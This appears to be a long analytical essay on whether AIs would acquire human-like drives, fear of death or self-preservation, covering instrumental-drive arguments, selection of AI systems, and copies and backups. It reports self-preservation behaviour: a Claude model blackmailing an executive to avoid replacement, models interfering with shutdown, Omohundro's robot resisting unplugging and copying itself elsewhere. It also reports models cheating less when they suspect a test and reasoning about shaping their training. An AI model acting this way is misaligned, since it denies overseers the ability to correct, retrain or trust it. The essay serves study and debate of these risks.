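In an exchange with Cannell, Byrnes imagined AIs that evolve social instincts in a simulation, among other AIs of similar power. Their reward functions would evolve to include rough ways of detecting other AIs. If such an AI then met humans, Byrnes said, it might treat them as members of its own group, as outsiders, or as objects to which social feelings don't apply. He said he had no idea which, and thought nobody could tell in advance.

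Cannell was less worried. People readily see minds in animals and even in inanimate objects, so he thought it would be strange if an AI that grew up around realistic simulated humans failed to recognise real ones. But recognising a mind doesn't guarantee caring about it. Byrnes gives the example that people sometimes respond to an animal with social feelings and sometimes, as when running a factory farm, with none.

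Copying human instincts instead of evolving new ones wouldn't remove the uncertainty. Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors for other humans that respond to faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch. In a later revision of his theory, he calls the reaction a "social attention reflex", by analogy with the startle reflex. Such detectors can miss people or respond to things that aren't people. An AI might therefore be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it might care so much about the welfare of teddy bears that it spent resources on them that people needed.

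Culture can also change what triggers these feelings. Byrnes speculates that before about 1300 to 800 BC, realistic images in the Near East seemed alive to adults, which would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed the statues of their gods and took the statues to visit each other.

An AI's attachment to its copies might depend largely on how they communicate. If an AI with human-like detectors exchanged only data files with its copies, it would get none of the cues those detectors respond to, such as faces and voices. It might then feel more for a teddy bear than for a program that was identical to it last week. If the copies instead met as animated characters with faces and voices, the same AI might become devoted to them. The copies would be equally closely related in both cases, so an engineer who chose the format to save bandwidth could unintentionally determine how attached the AI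 became.

### Many innate drives or a few

How often such mismatches occur depends partly on how many specific drives there are. Byrnes thinks human social life rests on perhaps 30 separate innate reactions, while he takes Cannell to expect about 5, though both numbers are rough. Cannell thinks a few general drives, mainly curiosity and a drive for empowerment, produce most of the rest through learning.

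*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) defines empowerment as the information capacity of the channel through which an agent acts on the world. This is max I(A; S), where A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent's sensors later register, and I measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing the actions. If an agent can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes, its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If everything it does has the same result, its empowerment is zero.

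*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) argues that long-lived animals have good reason to keep their options open whatever else they want, a drive it calls empowerment. Cannell cites experiments in which artificial agents with little more than an approximation of this drive learned to use keys, escape predators and open doors. The experiments used simple simulated worlds, and many gave the agent a model of its surroundings in advance. He derives the human drives for knowledge, status and fun from empowerment, and considers fear of death mostly learned too. His main exceptions are sexual attraction and the feelings that bind people to family and allies.

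One of their clearest disagreements is about status. Cannell thinks infants first learn to control their own limbs, then discover that what their parents think greatly affects their lives, and try to control that too. On this view, a separate drive for status would be unnecessary. Byrnes replies that some people care about status much more than others, and he is fairly sure the difference depends partly on genes. That would be odd if everybody had just learned that status is useful. He also points to people who pursue revenge even when it ruins everything else they want. Such revenge is good evidence against deriving all motives from empowerment, but Cannell accepts that anger is innate and regards revenge as what people plan when they are angry.

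Byrnes also argues that an infant couldn't calculate which actions will leave it with the most options, so evolution would have had to supply simple approximations, such as a fear of heights. Such approximations tend to fail in new environments. Cannell answers that infants do learn from a general signal of this kind, and cites work in neuroscience and machine learning. They disagree less than it sounds, since both think a full description of the human reward function might take thousands of lines of code.

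Neither Byrnes nor Cannell sets out what his view implies for every feature of software, but an example helps show how the views differ. Suppose an AI with human-like drives flies a cheap drone over a cliff. If it has an innate fear of heights, the view through the camera will frighten it, although a crash would destroy only the drone. If it has only a general drive for empowerment, it should learn to worry about the crash roughly in proportion to what the drone lets it do. Byrnes's view therefore predicts that some drives would respond to harmless things, while others would fail to respond to a real threat such as the deletion of every saved copy, because no innate cue accompanies it. Cannell's view predicts that motives would adjust to the AI's circumstances. An AI that doesn't age would have no reason to hurry, and one that could be copied might welcome copies as extra help. Cannell says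 that reproduction doesn't seem necessary for uploads.

But even an AI with a general drive for empowerment has to know whose options to count. Cannell acknowledges that an AI can calculate its future empowerment only if it can first identify itself in the future it predicts. A person's body makes this easy. A copyable AI might count only the program now running, or every program descended from the same saved copy. Deleting the running program would reduce the AI's empowerment to zero on the first count but hardly change it on the second. The few-drives view therefore still faces the problem of pointing at a learned concept, because the AI's concept of itself is also learned.

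The same ambiguity affects cooperation. Cannell expects two agents with the same goal and the same model of the world to coordinate almost automatically, like the two halves of a brain. He expects less coordination from agents that each seek their own empowerment. Two copies of a selfish AI have identical code, but each tries to increase the options of a different program, so they are in the same position as Shulman's B and C.

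A small set of general drives can also conflict. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) reports Abel's proof that no agent can maximise both empowerment and plasticity. Plasticity is roughly how far an agent's observations can change what it does. It isn't the same as curiosity, but the proof means somebody has to choose a balance between controlling the world and being changed by it. Human childhood and ageing shift that balance over a lifetime. An AI that doesn't age would have to get a schedule for that shift from its designers or do without one.

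### Leaving drives out

Designers might prefer to omit any human drives that would misfire in software or are unpleasant anywhere. Byrnes thinks this is partly possible. He believes that one circuit produces both picking fights and enjoying an enemy's suffering, while a separate one produces compassion for friends. Designers could then turn the first down to zero and the second up beyond human levels. In his 2026 notes, he says that an AI can and should do without spite, and that it could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims.

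However, he expects side effects and calls the situation a bit of a mess. In his theory, people grasp what others feel partly by briefly feeling it themselves, so an AI with no capacity for spite might be worse at empathy. He suggests designers may have to keep a very low level of spite in the AI, perhaps only during training.

Other drives may be impossible to separate. Byrnes thinks that sympathy and the wish for approval come from the same circuit, responding to two different situations, so a designer might be unable to produce compassion without status-seeking. Removing the wish for approval could be dangerous anyway, because Byrnes relies on it to produce pride and respect for other people's wishes. An AI with sympathy alone might maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin.

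Byrnes would also leave loneliness, play, love and lust out of an AI, since he sees no use for them in making it safe. When a reader questioned this, he conceded that if one AI ended up in charge of the world, anything missing from its values might be permanently missing from the future. Yudkowsky has made a similar argument about boredom.

A good choice of drives might not last. Byrnes expects competition to push developers towards replacing generous AIs with selfish, ruthless ones. If compassion and spite have separate controls, a careless developer could remove compassion as easily as a careful one could remove spite. The employers Hanson describes would have to find a suitable person to scan, but this developer would only have to change a setting once and copy the result.

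## The view that an AI has none of these drives unless it is given them

An AI whose designers never tried to copy human drives might have none of them, because it wouldn't share the evolutionary history that produced them.

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI safety, points out that no AI descends from creatures with a single viewpoint and a body that had to survive long enough to reproduce. He accepts that people could build an AI that resembled an animal, but complains that safety researchers often treat the resemblance as inevitable. He makes the same complaint about the standard model of a rational agent, because its inventors meant it as an idealised human.

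In *The Selfish Machine* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a more detailed case about selfishness. They argue that selfish drives come from blind natural selection, whereas developing AI is more like breeding dogs. But in a post with the same title, Boudry says that Friederich is much more worried about AI than he is, and that they had spent years trying to persuade each other.

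### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich were answering the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), who argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution will make AIs selfish whatever their developers intend. Natural selection doesn't require genes, but it does require that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread more than others. AI programs differ from one another, companies base new versions on old ones, and some programs attract far more users and imitators than others. Hendrycks concludes that selection will act on AIs, and that it could act very fast because millions of generations of software might fit into one human lifetime.

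Selection favours whatever spreads, however unpleasant. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. Hendrycks gives a commercial equivalent in which one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a competitor tells its own AI only to avoid getting caught. The competitor's AI has more options and will do better whenever undetected crime is profitable, so other companies will copy it, even though none of them wanted a selfish AI.

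Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that helps a program spread at others' expense, whether or not the program intends anything. A program could therefore be selfish in his sense without fearing death or wanting offspring. Boudry and Friederich use the word in a more ordinary sense, calling an AI selfish if its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, regardless of what its designers want.

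Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets all three requirements, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, largely by killing the ones that attacked people or preventing them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that what matters is who controls reproduction. By this standard, house cats barely count as domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Language models easily count, because their developers decide what to build next. GPT-5 didn't arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Developers also try to remove any sign of deceit or power-seeking that they find.

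Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection happens, but argue that it largely determines what selection produces. The dogs are good evidence for this. They also warn that a domesticated AI needn't be safe. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army might want an AI that is good at killing. Such an AI could be very dangerous even if it didn't mind being destroyed.

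Competition between companies might still produce traits that no one chose. Boudry and Friederich reply that air travel became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers cared about crashes and governments regulated the industry. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed its poor security. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has more uses than an aeroplane and is harder to understand. But breeders could select for the traits they wanted without knowing anything about DNA, although they occasionally produced a poisonous potato.

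The comparison with air travel is weakest for traits that buyers can't see. Passengers hear about a crash, but a customer may never discover that an AI lied. Hendrycks points out that merely appearing useful can help a product spread. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI that deceives people to survive selection must already be selfish, so the deception can't explain where its selfishness came from. That is a fair reply about scheming, but it doesn't cover flattery or hiding mistakes, which can win approval without any selfish aim and so could become more common over many versions.

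The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels recently renewed the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They contrast breeders, who control which programs reproduce, with ecosystems, where nobody has that control. In his Quillette reply, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry treats this as much the same distinction as his own. A longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, goes through their examples.

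One of these examples is Tierra, a closed digital world in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of the parasites. Tierra is good evidence that software can become selfish when no one chooses which programs reproduce. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some current research is gradually approaching this situation, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding programs rewrite themselves. Boudry disagrees, because a program in that system becomes a parent largely by scoring well on coding tests that people set.

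The three researchers also point out that farmers bred animals for traits like milk yield and coat colour, which don't affect whether a farmer can control the animal. AI developers are selecting for intelligence, which might affect whether they can control the AI. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program has no information about its operator or its off switch, so it is weak evidence about whether people can control a language model that reads its operator's email.

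Their other objection is that no single breeder is in charge, since anyone can download and modify an open model. Boudry compares this to medieval farmers, who created crop varieties through thousands of separate decisions. He thinks having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish in the same way. But some breeders may want an AI that attacks computers or keeps people hooked, and Boudry accepts that this could do a lot of harm.

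He also concedes that some AIs will probably "go feral" one day, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. Once programs were copying themselves without permission, attempts to delete them would spare the ones best at avoiding deletion, much as antibiotics spare resistant bacteria. He expects a long arms race, like the one with computer viruses, that neither side finally wins. One of his readers adds that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. By analogy, an escaped AI would start with the temperament its developers had given it.

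Even then, selection might not produce anything like a human drive. Computer viruses already spread and avoid removal, but nobody thinks they are afraid. Fear is one way animals stay alive, and a program that could copy itself to a hundred machines in a second might survive without it.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that a very intelligent AI would leave its own evolution to chance. It would plan its successors, and they see no reason to call that process blind. But it would plan them to serve the goals it already had, and it might want to survive to see the plan through. That possibility doesn't depend on natural selection, and they leave it out of their paper.

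### Survival as a means to something else

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's usual example is a robot that wants only to win games of chess (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009). The robot will try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it would then never win another game, although its designers gave it no wish to live. For similar reasons, it will try to break into other computers and copy itself onto them.

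Omohundro called these tendencies drives. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, considers the word misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. The chess robot's goal of staying on is only instrumental, so it would have no reason to avoid being unplugged once it had determined that there would be no more chess, whereas people usually want to survive even when they have nothing left to accomplish.

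Contrary to human intuition, Bostrom says that software that can copy itself needn't care much about preserving any particular running copy. It has more reason to protect its final goals, because a future version with different goals would stop working towards the present ones. He suggests that it may sometimes make more sense to tell such programs apart by their goals than by their memories or personalities.

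How much one copy matters depends on the goal. Suppose fifty copies of a program are looking for a cure for a disease, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent. Deleting one copy reduces this by about 0.06 of a percentage point. If there were only one copy, deleting it would reduce the chance from 10 per cent to zero. The chess robots' goal is to win as many games as possible, so losing one robot in fifty reduces their wins by a fiftieth, unless somebody starts a replacement from a saved copy.

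The argument can even favour self-destruction. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* suggests that if two AIs have the same goal, the less capable one might destroy itself so that the more capable one could take over. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, thinks that copies would usually still try to preserve themselves, because each is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. This reason should be weak just after copying, when a program could check that the other is identical. It becomes stronger as the copies learn different things, or if an operator might have edited one of them.

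An AI that reasoned this way might accept the deletion of 49 of its 50 copies but fight hard to save the last one. It might also resist a change to the goals of all 50 more strongly than the loss of most of them, because one copy with the original goals could start again. A frightened person probably wouldn't rank these threats the same way. The reasoning assumes a goal about the world, such as curing the disease, and it changes if the goal refers to the program itself.

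In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry argues that expecting an AI to develop these drives on its own assumes too much about what having a goal involves. Animals have goals that persist from one situation to the next because natural selection favored staying alive. A chess program's goal exists only within the game, and no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate. He says designers should give AIs similarly limited goals, which apply only while the AI is running and always give way to new instructions. They might also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the reward to zero.

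Boudry's readers pressed him on this in the discussion at Human Progress. He gave the example of a drone ordered to find its target and blow itself up, which has no instinct for self-preservation. A reader replied that the drone still has to survive until it reaches the target. Omohundro's argument predicts this. Boudry answered that the drone wouldn't care if someone cancelled the order, but that is true only if its designers made obeying cancellations part of its goal.

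Another reader cited Alex Turner's proof that, in a broad class of formal decision problems, most reward functions make it best to keep one's options open, which usually means not being switched off. The same reader said that training may give a system different goals from the ones its designers specified. The second point is the more serious problem for Boudry's rule about rewards, because a system that loses its reward whenever somebody catches it resisting shutdown might learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning to accept shutdown.

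The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Omohundro said only that the tendencies appear unless somebody counteracts them, and Boudry thinks designers should counteract them. They disagree about how easy that is. Boudry is right that intelligence alone doesn't create a wish to survive, but designers may not follow his advice, and it may not work if they do.

### What human writing supplies

A language model can write like someone who is afraid to die even if it has no evolutionary history or long-term plans. Its training text includes people pleading for their lives and many stories about frightened machines. Boudry's essay opens with one of the best-known examples, the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the computer HAL begs an astronaut to stop disconnecting it.

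In the most famous example, a simulation, one of Anthropic's Claude models handled email at a fictional company where an executive was planning to replace it. It found evidence that he was having an affair and threatened to reveal this unless he cancelled the wipe scheduled for five o'clock. In Human Progress, Boudry argues that the model was continuing a story. He says the details all pointed towards blackmail, and the fictional colleagues wrote about the wipe as if a friend were about to be executed. He quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says the same model would have produced romance if placed in a romance novel.

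Anthropic had already reported a similar test in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report released with the model in May 2025. The model resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said that its replacement was more capable and shared its values. Instrumental reasoning can't easily explain this, because such a replacement should have pursued the model's goals at least as well. But the model resorted to blackmail more often when the replacement had different values, as instrumental reasoning would predict. Role-play may explain most of the behaviour, and a concern about values may explain some of it.

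In other experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Boudry regards this as role-play too, since the same models comply when the wording is different. A reader at Human Progress agreed that today's models have no stable drive to survive, but objected to Boudry's claim that they are completely indifferent to shutdown. The reader argued that if a model cares about finishing a task, in whatever sense a model can care, it presumably cares about not being stopped halfway. Boudry still called the behaviour role-play, but agreed that an AI can do serious damage without wanting anything. For that reason, he wouldn't give today's models free access to anyone's email or bank account.

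Models also express human-like feelings in less dramatic situations. The welfare assessment Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 reported that the model occasionally expressed sadness when a conversation was ending, and sometimes suggested that the current instance would die. It also sometimes avoided long manual counting and similar repetitive work. Anthropic thought this aversion to tedium was unlikely to be a major welfare problem, but notable because customers use Claude for a lot of dull work.

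Both behaviours have obvious precedents in human writing, where people are sad at partings and skip the boring parts of a job. But the counting may instead have come from training that rewarded the model for finishing quickly. The remark about dying applies a human concept that fits only loosely, since it treats one conversation as a life when the same model was holding many others at that moment and would start more the next day.

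A stranger example is GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report noticing, in transcripts of routine tests at the safety organisation Apollo Research, that the model occasionally reasoned about how its behaviour would affect later models. In some transcripts it considered that developers might train on what it was writing, so that a bad action now would make similar actions more likely later. In others it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future when deciding what to do. Nobody had asked it to think about this, and the tasks didn't mention training or future models.

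Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. The researchers worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, avoid correction and pursue those goals later.

GLM-5.3's reasoning focused on the character of its successors, and apparently not on whether the model itself would go on running. This is closer to Bostrom's prediction that software would guard its goals more than any particular copy, and it doesn't resemble a fear of death. Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning grew out of habits the model acquired during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, when it learned to think at length about how its answers would be scored. It doesn't seem to come mainly from human stories.

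### Imitation, instrumental reasoning or a stable preference

A model that pleads not to be shut down might be imitating people, protecting its task, or expressing a stable preference for continuing. A single transcript isn't enough to tell which. A better test would vary how the shutdown is described separately from its consequences.

Suppose a model is translating a long book, and its operator plans to end the run tonight. In some trials the model learns this through a series of emotional emails from colleagues, and in others through one plain sentence. The operator also says either that an identical copy will finish the translation or that nobody will. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of objections from the model.

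| What the model learns | If it is imitating | If it is protecting its task | If it prefers to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional emails; a copy will finish the book | Objects | Accepts | Objects |
| Plain notice; nobody will finish the book | Accepts | Objects | Objects |
| Plain notice; a copy will finish the book | Accepts | Accepts | Objects |

Researchers would need to repeat this with many tasks, wordings and languages, since a preference that a model expresses in English but not in French probably isn't stable. They could also make continuing lower the model's score on something else it normally tries to do well. If the preference disappears when the score drops only slightly, it is weak.

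The results wouldn't always be as clear as those in the table. Developers train a model to play much the same assistant in every conversation. If that character dislikes endings, the model may object even to a plain notice, and a test of behaviour can hardly separate imitation from preference. Training a second model without any text about death or threatened machines would be expensive, but it would show whether the objections came from human writing. Even if they did, that wouldn't prove they were only an act, because people also learn many of their preferences from others.

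Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

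In some scenarios, researchers at OpenAI couldn't tell whether a model believed it was in a test or in training, because its reasoning about how it was being assessed had become so elaborate by the end of one training process. They also point out that a model can correctly recognise a test and still be wrong about which answer the test rewards. A model in the translation experiment might object to being ended, or accept it, because it thinks the researchers want that response. Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for such reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model.

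### What Anthropic tells its models and does with old ones

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, addresses endings directly. It describes Claude as a new kind of entity and encourages it to work out what memory and continuity mean for something like itself, without assuming that its situation must mirror a human's. In effect, Anthropic is trying to keep Claude from automatically applying concepts it learned from people to itself. The constitution also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, which includes people's ability to stop or retrain it.

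This makes Claude's own statements harder to interpret. A model may sound frightened because it learned from frightened people, or calm because it also learned from a document encouraging it to think afresh, whether or not it has any preference about ending.

In November 2025 Anthropic also promised to keep the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model has about the development and use of future models, though it didn't promise to act on them. It made these commitments partly for safety, because Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to make such interviews standard and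 to give more support to users who had become attached to a particular model.

Keeping the weights makes retirement more like a pause than a deletion, because Anthropic could run the model again. How much this would reassure a model depends on why it objected. If it wanted to finish a task, storage would help little, since it can't work while stored. If it feared permanent loss, the promise to keep the weights would remove much of the reason for that fear. If it was imitating what it had read, the promise might matter most to later models, whose training text will include accounts of a company that kept its old models.

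## Fear of death in a system that can be paused and restored

Anthropic's promise to keep its old models would do little to calm an AI if pain, rather than permanent loss, triggered its fear. Whether an AI with human drives would have that kind of fear depends on how much of the human fear of death is innate.

### Whether people are born afraid of death

Byrnes and Cannell argued briefly online about why people try to stay alive. Byrnes suggested that evolution might have made people love being alive for its own sake, or that people might work out that they have to be alive to get the other things they want. Cannell thought this a bad example, because nobody is born with a concept of death and the wish to avoid it is mostly a learned instrumental goal. In his account, babies are born wanting to keep their options open, and anyone with that drive who learns what death is will immediately see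 it as terrible. Byrnes agreed, and said that avoiding bodily injury would have been a better example. Pain is an innate drive that exists to prevent injury, but a footballer may also avoid getting hurt because there is a big match on Sunday.

Humans also seem to have an innate suffocation alarm, which experimenters can easily set off. Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007), in *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, had 64 healthy volunteers inhale air containing 0, 9, 17.5 or 35 per cent carbon dioxide, without telling them which mixture they were getting. The more carbon dioxide they inhaled, the worse they felt, and their reports matched the psychiatric definition of panic. *Chronic immobilization stress occludes in vivo cortical activation in an animal model* describes one hypothesis, that the gas triggers an alarm that evolved to detect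 suffocation.

Neuroscientists long assumed that fear depends on the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. But when Justin Feinstein of the University of Iowa and his colleagues gave 35 per cent carbon dioxide to three people with damage to the amygdala on both sides, they had panic attacks. Scientific American's *Humans Can Feel Terror Even If They Lack Brain's "Fear Center"* concludes that people have more than one route to panic. Byrnes assigns the amygdala to the learning part of the brain, so the result fits his view that the steering part supplies basic alarms ready-made. The support is weak because there were only three patients and the amygdala is a small piece of the learning part.

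The suffocation alarm responds to carbon dioxide. It goes off in volunteers who inhale the gas but are in no danger of suffocating, and it does not go off when a doctor tells a patient that a tumour will be fatal. The patient needs a learned concept of death to be frightened by that news.

Children take years to acquire a concept of death. Those under three typically don't fear death because they have no concrete idea of what it involves, according to Zero to Three's *Discussing Death With Young Children*. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that most preschoolers think of death as something like a long sleep, in which the dead can still feel hungry, hear and dream. Between the ages of 4 and 11, they gradually learn that death is final, that it ends all thought and feeling, and that it will happen to them. Barrett and Behne (2005) describe a theory that would explain the delay, in which young children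 have no built-in principles for understanding death because they don't yet know what keeps a body alive. This evidence favours Cannell, although a late start doesn't prove that something is learned, since puberty also starts late and isn't learned.

Slaughter and Griffiths (2007), in *Death Understanding and Fear of Death in Young Children*, interviewed 90 children aged 4 to 8 and found that those who understood death better feared it less. This is evidence against the simplest version of Cannell's account, in which understanding death makes it frightening. Perhaps a child who imagines lying awake and hungry in a grave has more to fear than one who knows that the dead feel nothing. If so, the fear depends on exactly what someone believes about death, and an AI could have badly mistaken beliefs about its own backups.

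Terror management theory, from social psychology, gives the learned concept of death a much larger role. According to the theory, knowing they will die distresses people, and they build and defend cultural values partly to relieve that distress. If the theory is right, an AI that didn't face certain death might lack a motive behind much of human culture.

To test how thoughts of death affect people, experimenters usually have some participants write about their own death and others write about something unpleasant. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, did this in 22 laboratories in 11 countries, with dental pain as the alternative topic and about 3,400 participants in the final analysis. Some participants then completed word fragments such as COFF_ _, which could become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced more death-related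 words, especially if they did the task straight away.

This shows that writing about death makes people think about death. The theory also requires that those thoughts change people's attitudes, and the evidence for that is much weaker. In a 1994 experiment, Americans who had reflected on their own death more strongly preferred the author of a pro-American essay to the author of an anti-American one. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes an attempt to repeat this in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 participants. Half the laboratories used a procedure based on advice from the original authors, and half designed their own. Neither group found the effect. The timing may have mattered, because the laboratories collected the data around the 2016 presidential election, and at least one of the original authors had said they wouldn't run the study then. But *Mortality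 salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more failed replications, one with 101 people in Norway and one with 784 Americans online.

Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, reviewed at least 643 studies of reminders of death. They concluded that some contain real effects, but that most had too few participants to detect them reliably and many individual findings may be spurious. They advise planning new studies around an expected correlation of 0.18, which would mean that the reminder explains about 3 per cent of the variation in people's responses. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) is harsher, and suggests that the review may discredit terror management theory for good. People may fear death a great deal even if the theory is wrong, but there is little reason to think that an AI would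 need a hidden terror of death to have values like ours.

Many religions teach that death isn't final, so religious belief is loosely comparable to having a backup. *The religious correlates of death anxiety* combined 100 studies and found only a weak tendency for more religious people to fear death less. The comparison is limited because religious people may have doubts or fear judgement, but the finding suggests that someone who sincerely believed in her backup might still fear death.

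### Six things an operator could do

Suppose an archive uses a brain-like AI to restore damaged films. Its designers gave it human-like alarms for injury and suffocation, and it has learned about death from people. It wants to restore as many reels as possible. It has worked for six years and restores 100 a month. Its operator might pause it for a month, delete it just after making a backup, delete it when the only backup is five years old, delete one of ten copies, retrain it to want something else, or delete every copy and backup.

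The alarms respond only to the signals their designers connected to them, so they may not respond to any of these. If a low battery triggered the suffocation alarm, the AI would panic before a harmless pause but stay calm while somebody erased its last saved copy. Even a trivial change made by retraining might set off an alarm if the operator used a pain-like signal to make it.

The learned concept of death is harder to apply. *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death* lists seven parts of the scientific concept. Death ends all bodily and mental functions, nobody comes back from it, it happens to all living things and only to them, it will happen to oneself, it is inevitable, a breakdown of the body causes it, and nobody can know in advance exactly when it will happen. These normally go together in a human death, but in software some can be true without the others.

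A pause stops all the AI's functions for a month, but the operator can reverse it. That resembles the preschooler's idea of death as a long sleep, and most adults wouldn't call it death. *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?* (2009) treats death as the irreversible termination of a process, so a reversible pause wouldn't count under that definition either. However, an operator who meant to restart the AI might go bankrupt first, so whether a pause was a death may depend on what happens years later. The AI's goal also gives it a milder reason to object, because it would lose 100 reels of work in a month's pause, or more if the films are decaying in the meantime.

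If the operator saves the AI, deletes it a minute later and then starts the backup, the deleted run will never resume, but a program with almost all the same memories carries on. We can't tell from the human concept of death which of these facts matters, because no human has ever had to choose between them. But given its goal, the AI has almost no reason to object, since the archive loses only a minute's work. Hanson likewise expects emulations to treat the deletion of a short-lived copy as forgetting.

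If the AI is restarted from a five-year-old backup, it has one year of experience instead of six. The 6,000 reels it restored in the missing years still exist, but the skill it gained is gone. If the younger version restores only 60 reels a month instead of 100, the archive gets 40 fewer each month until the AI catches up. The AI should therefore want a newer backup, and once it had one, its goal might give it no further reason to object. The concept of death fits this case better than it fits the one-minute loss, because five years of memories and changes in character are gone for good.

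Deleting one of ten copies reduces monthly output by a tenth until the operator starts a replacement. How closely this resembles a death depends on when the copies separated. If the deleted copy had worked apart from the others for five years, as much is lost as when an operator restores a five-year-old backup. The main difference is that the surviving versions are already running rather than in storage.

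Suppose the operator retrains every copy to edit advertisements and have no interest in old films. Apart from any interruption for training, the AI's functions continue, so hardly any part of the concept of death applies. But the AI would never restore another film, so its present goal gives it a strong reason to resist, as Bostrom's argument predicts. People might partly share this concern. A mother who learned that she would wake tomorrow with no love for her children might dread the morning, even though she would be alive and content.

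Only the deletion of every copy and backup comes close to a human death, though no body breaks down and the deletion need not be inevitable. Even then, the AI's goal may not give it a reason to object. If a film archive has bought a program that restores 300 reels a month, an AI that wants only restored films should be willing to be deleted to free the hardware. An AI with human-like drives could therefore panic at a low battery and resist retraining, yet calmly accept its complete destruction.

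### Whether a restored copy is the same person

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines Shriya, a conscious AI with ordinary human emotions and a robot body, who pays for a backup once a year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a backup made five months earlier. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. She has to retake a knitting course, and her neighbour Alaleh tells her what she has missed. Schwitzgebel compares this to losing a life in a video game and going back to a save point, and suggests that the backup may be why Shriya was willing to jump.

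Schwitzgebel then makes the backup older. If Shriya dies at 35, she might come back as she was at 25. If the last backup dates from when she was five, the restored child would probably grow into a very different person, and the accident would be much more like an ordinary death. He concludes that death and being the same person would become matters of degree. Obligations might too. The original Shriya promised in July to lecture in China, but the restored Shriya can't remember promising and dreads the trip. Schwitzgebel thinks perhaps she should go if the backup is five months old, but maybe not if it is five years old.

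Parfit's work supports treating Shriya's death as a partial loss. Moore and Gottlieb's lecture notes, *Never forget where you came from*, summarise his argument, which relies partly on a case called the Branch Line. A machine scans a traveller on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars, but damages the traveller's heart, leaving him a few days to live. The replica isn't the traveller, since both are alive during those days. Parfit nevertheless argues that the traveller has as much reason to care about the replica's future as about his own. In his view, what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, the links of memory, intention and character between a person at one time and a person at another. These links can be stronger or weaker, unlike identity, which is all or nothing.

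When her parachute fails, Shriya is in much the same position as the traveller. The restored Shriya will share everything up to March, but not the five months since. If Parfit is right, Shriya has good reason to regret losing those months but much less reason to fear death than a human parachutist has, though she would have more to fear if the backup were older.

Parfit's argument concerns what people have reason to fear, which may differ from what they feel. He pointed out that evolution would have given animals a special concern for their own futures whether or not that concern was justified, because animals without it were more likely to die before reproducing. An emulation could accept his whole argument and still be terrified during a fatal fall.

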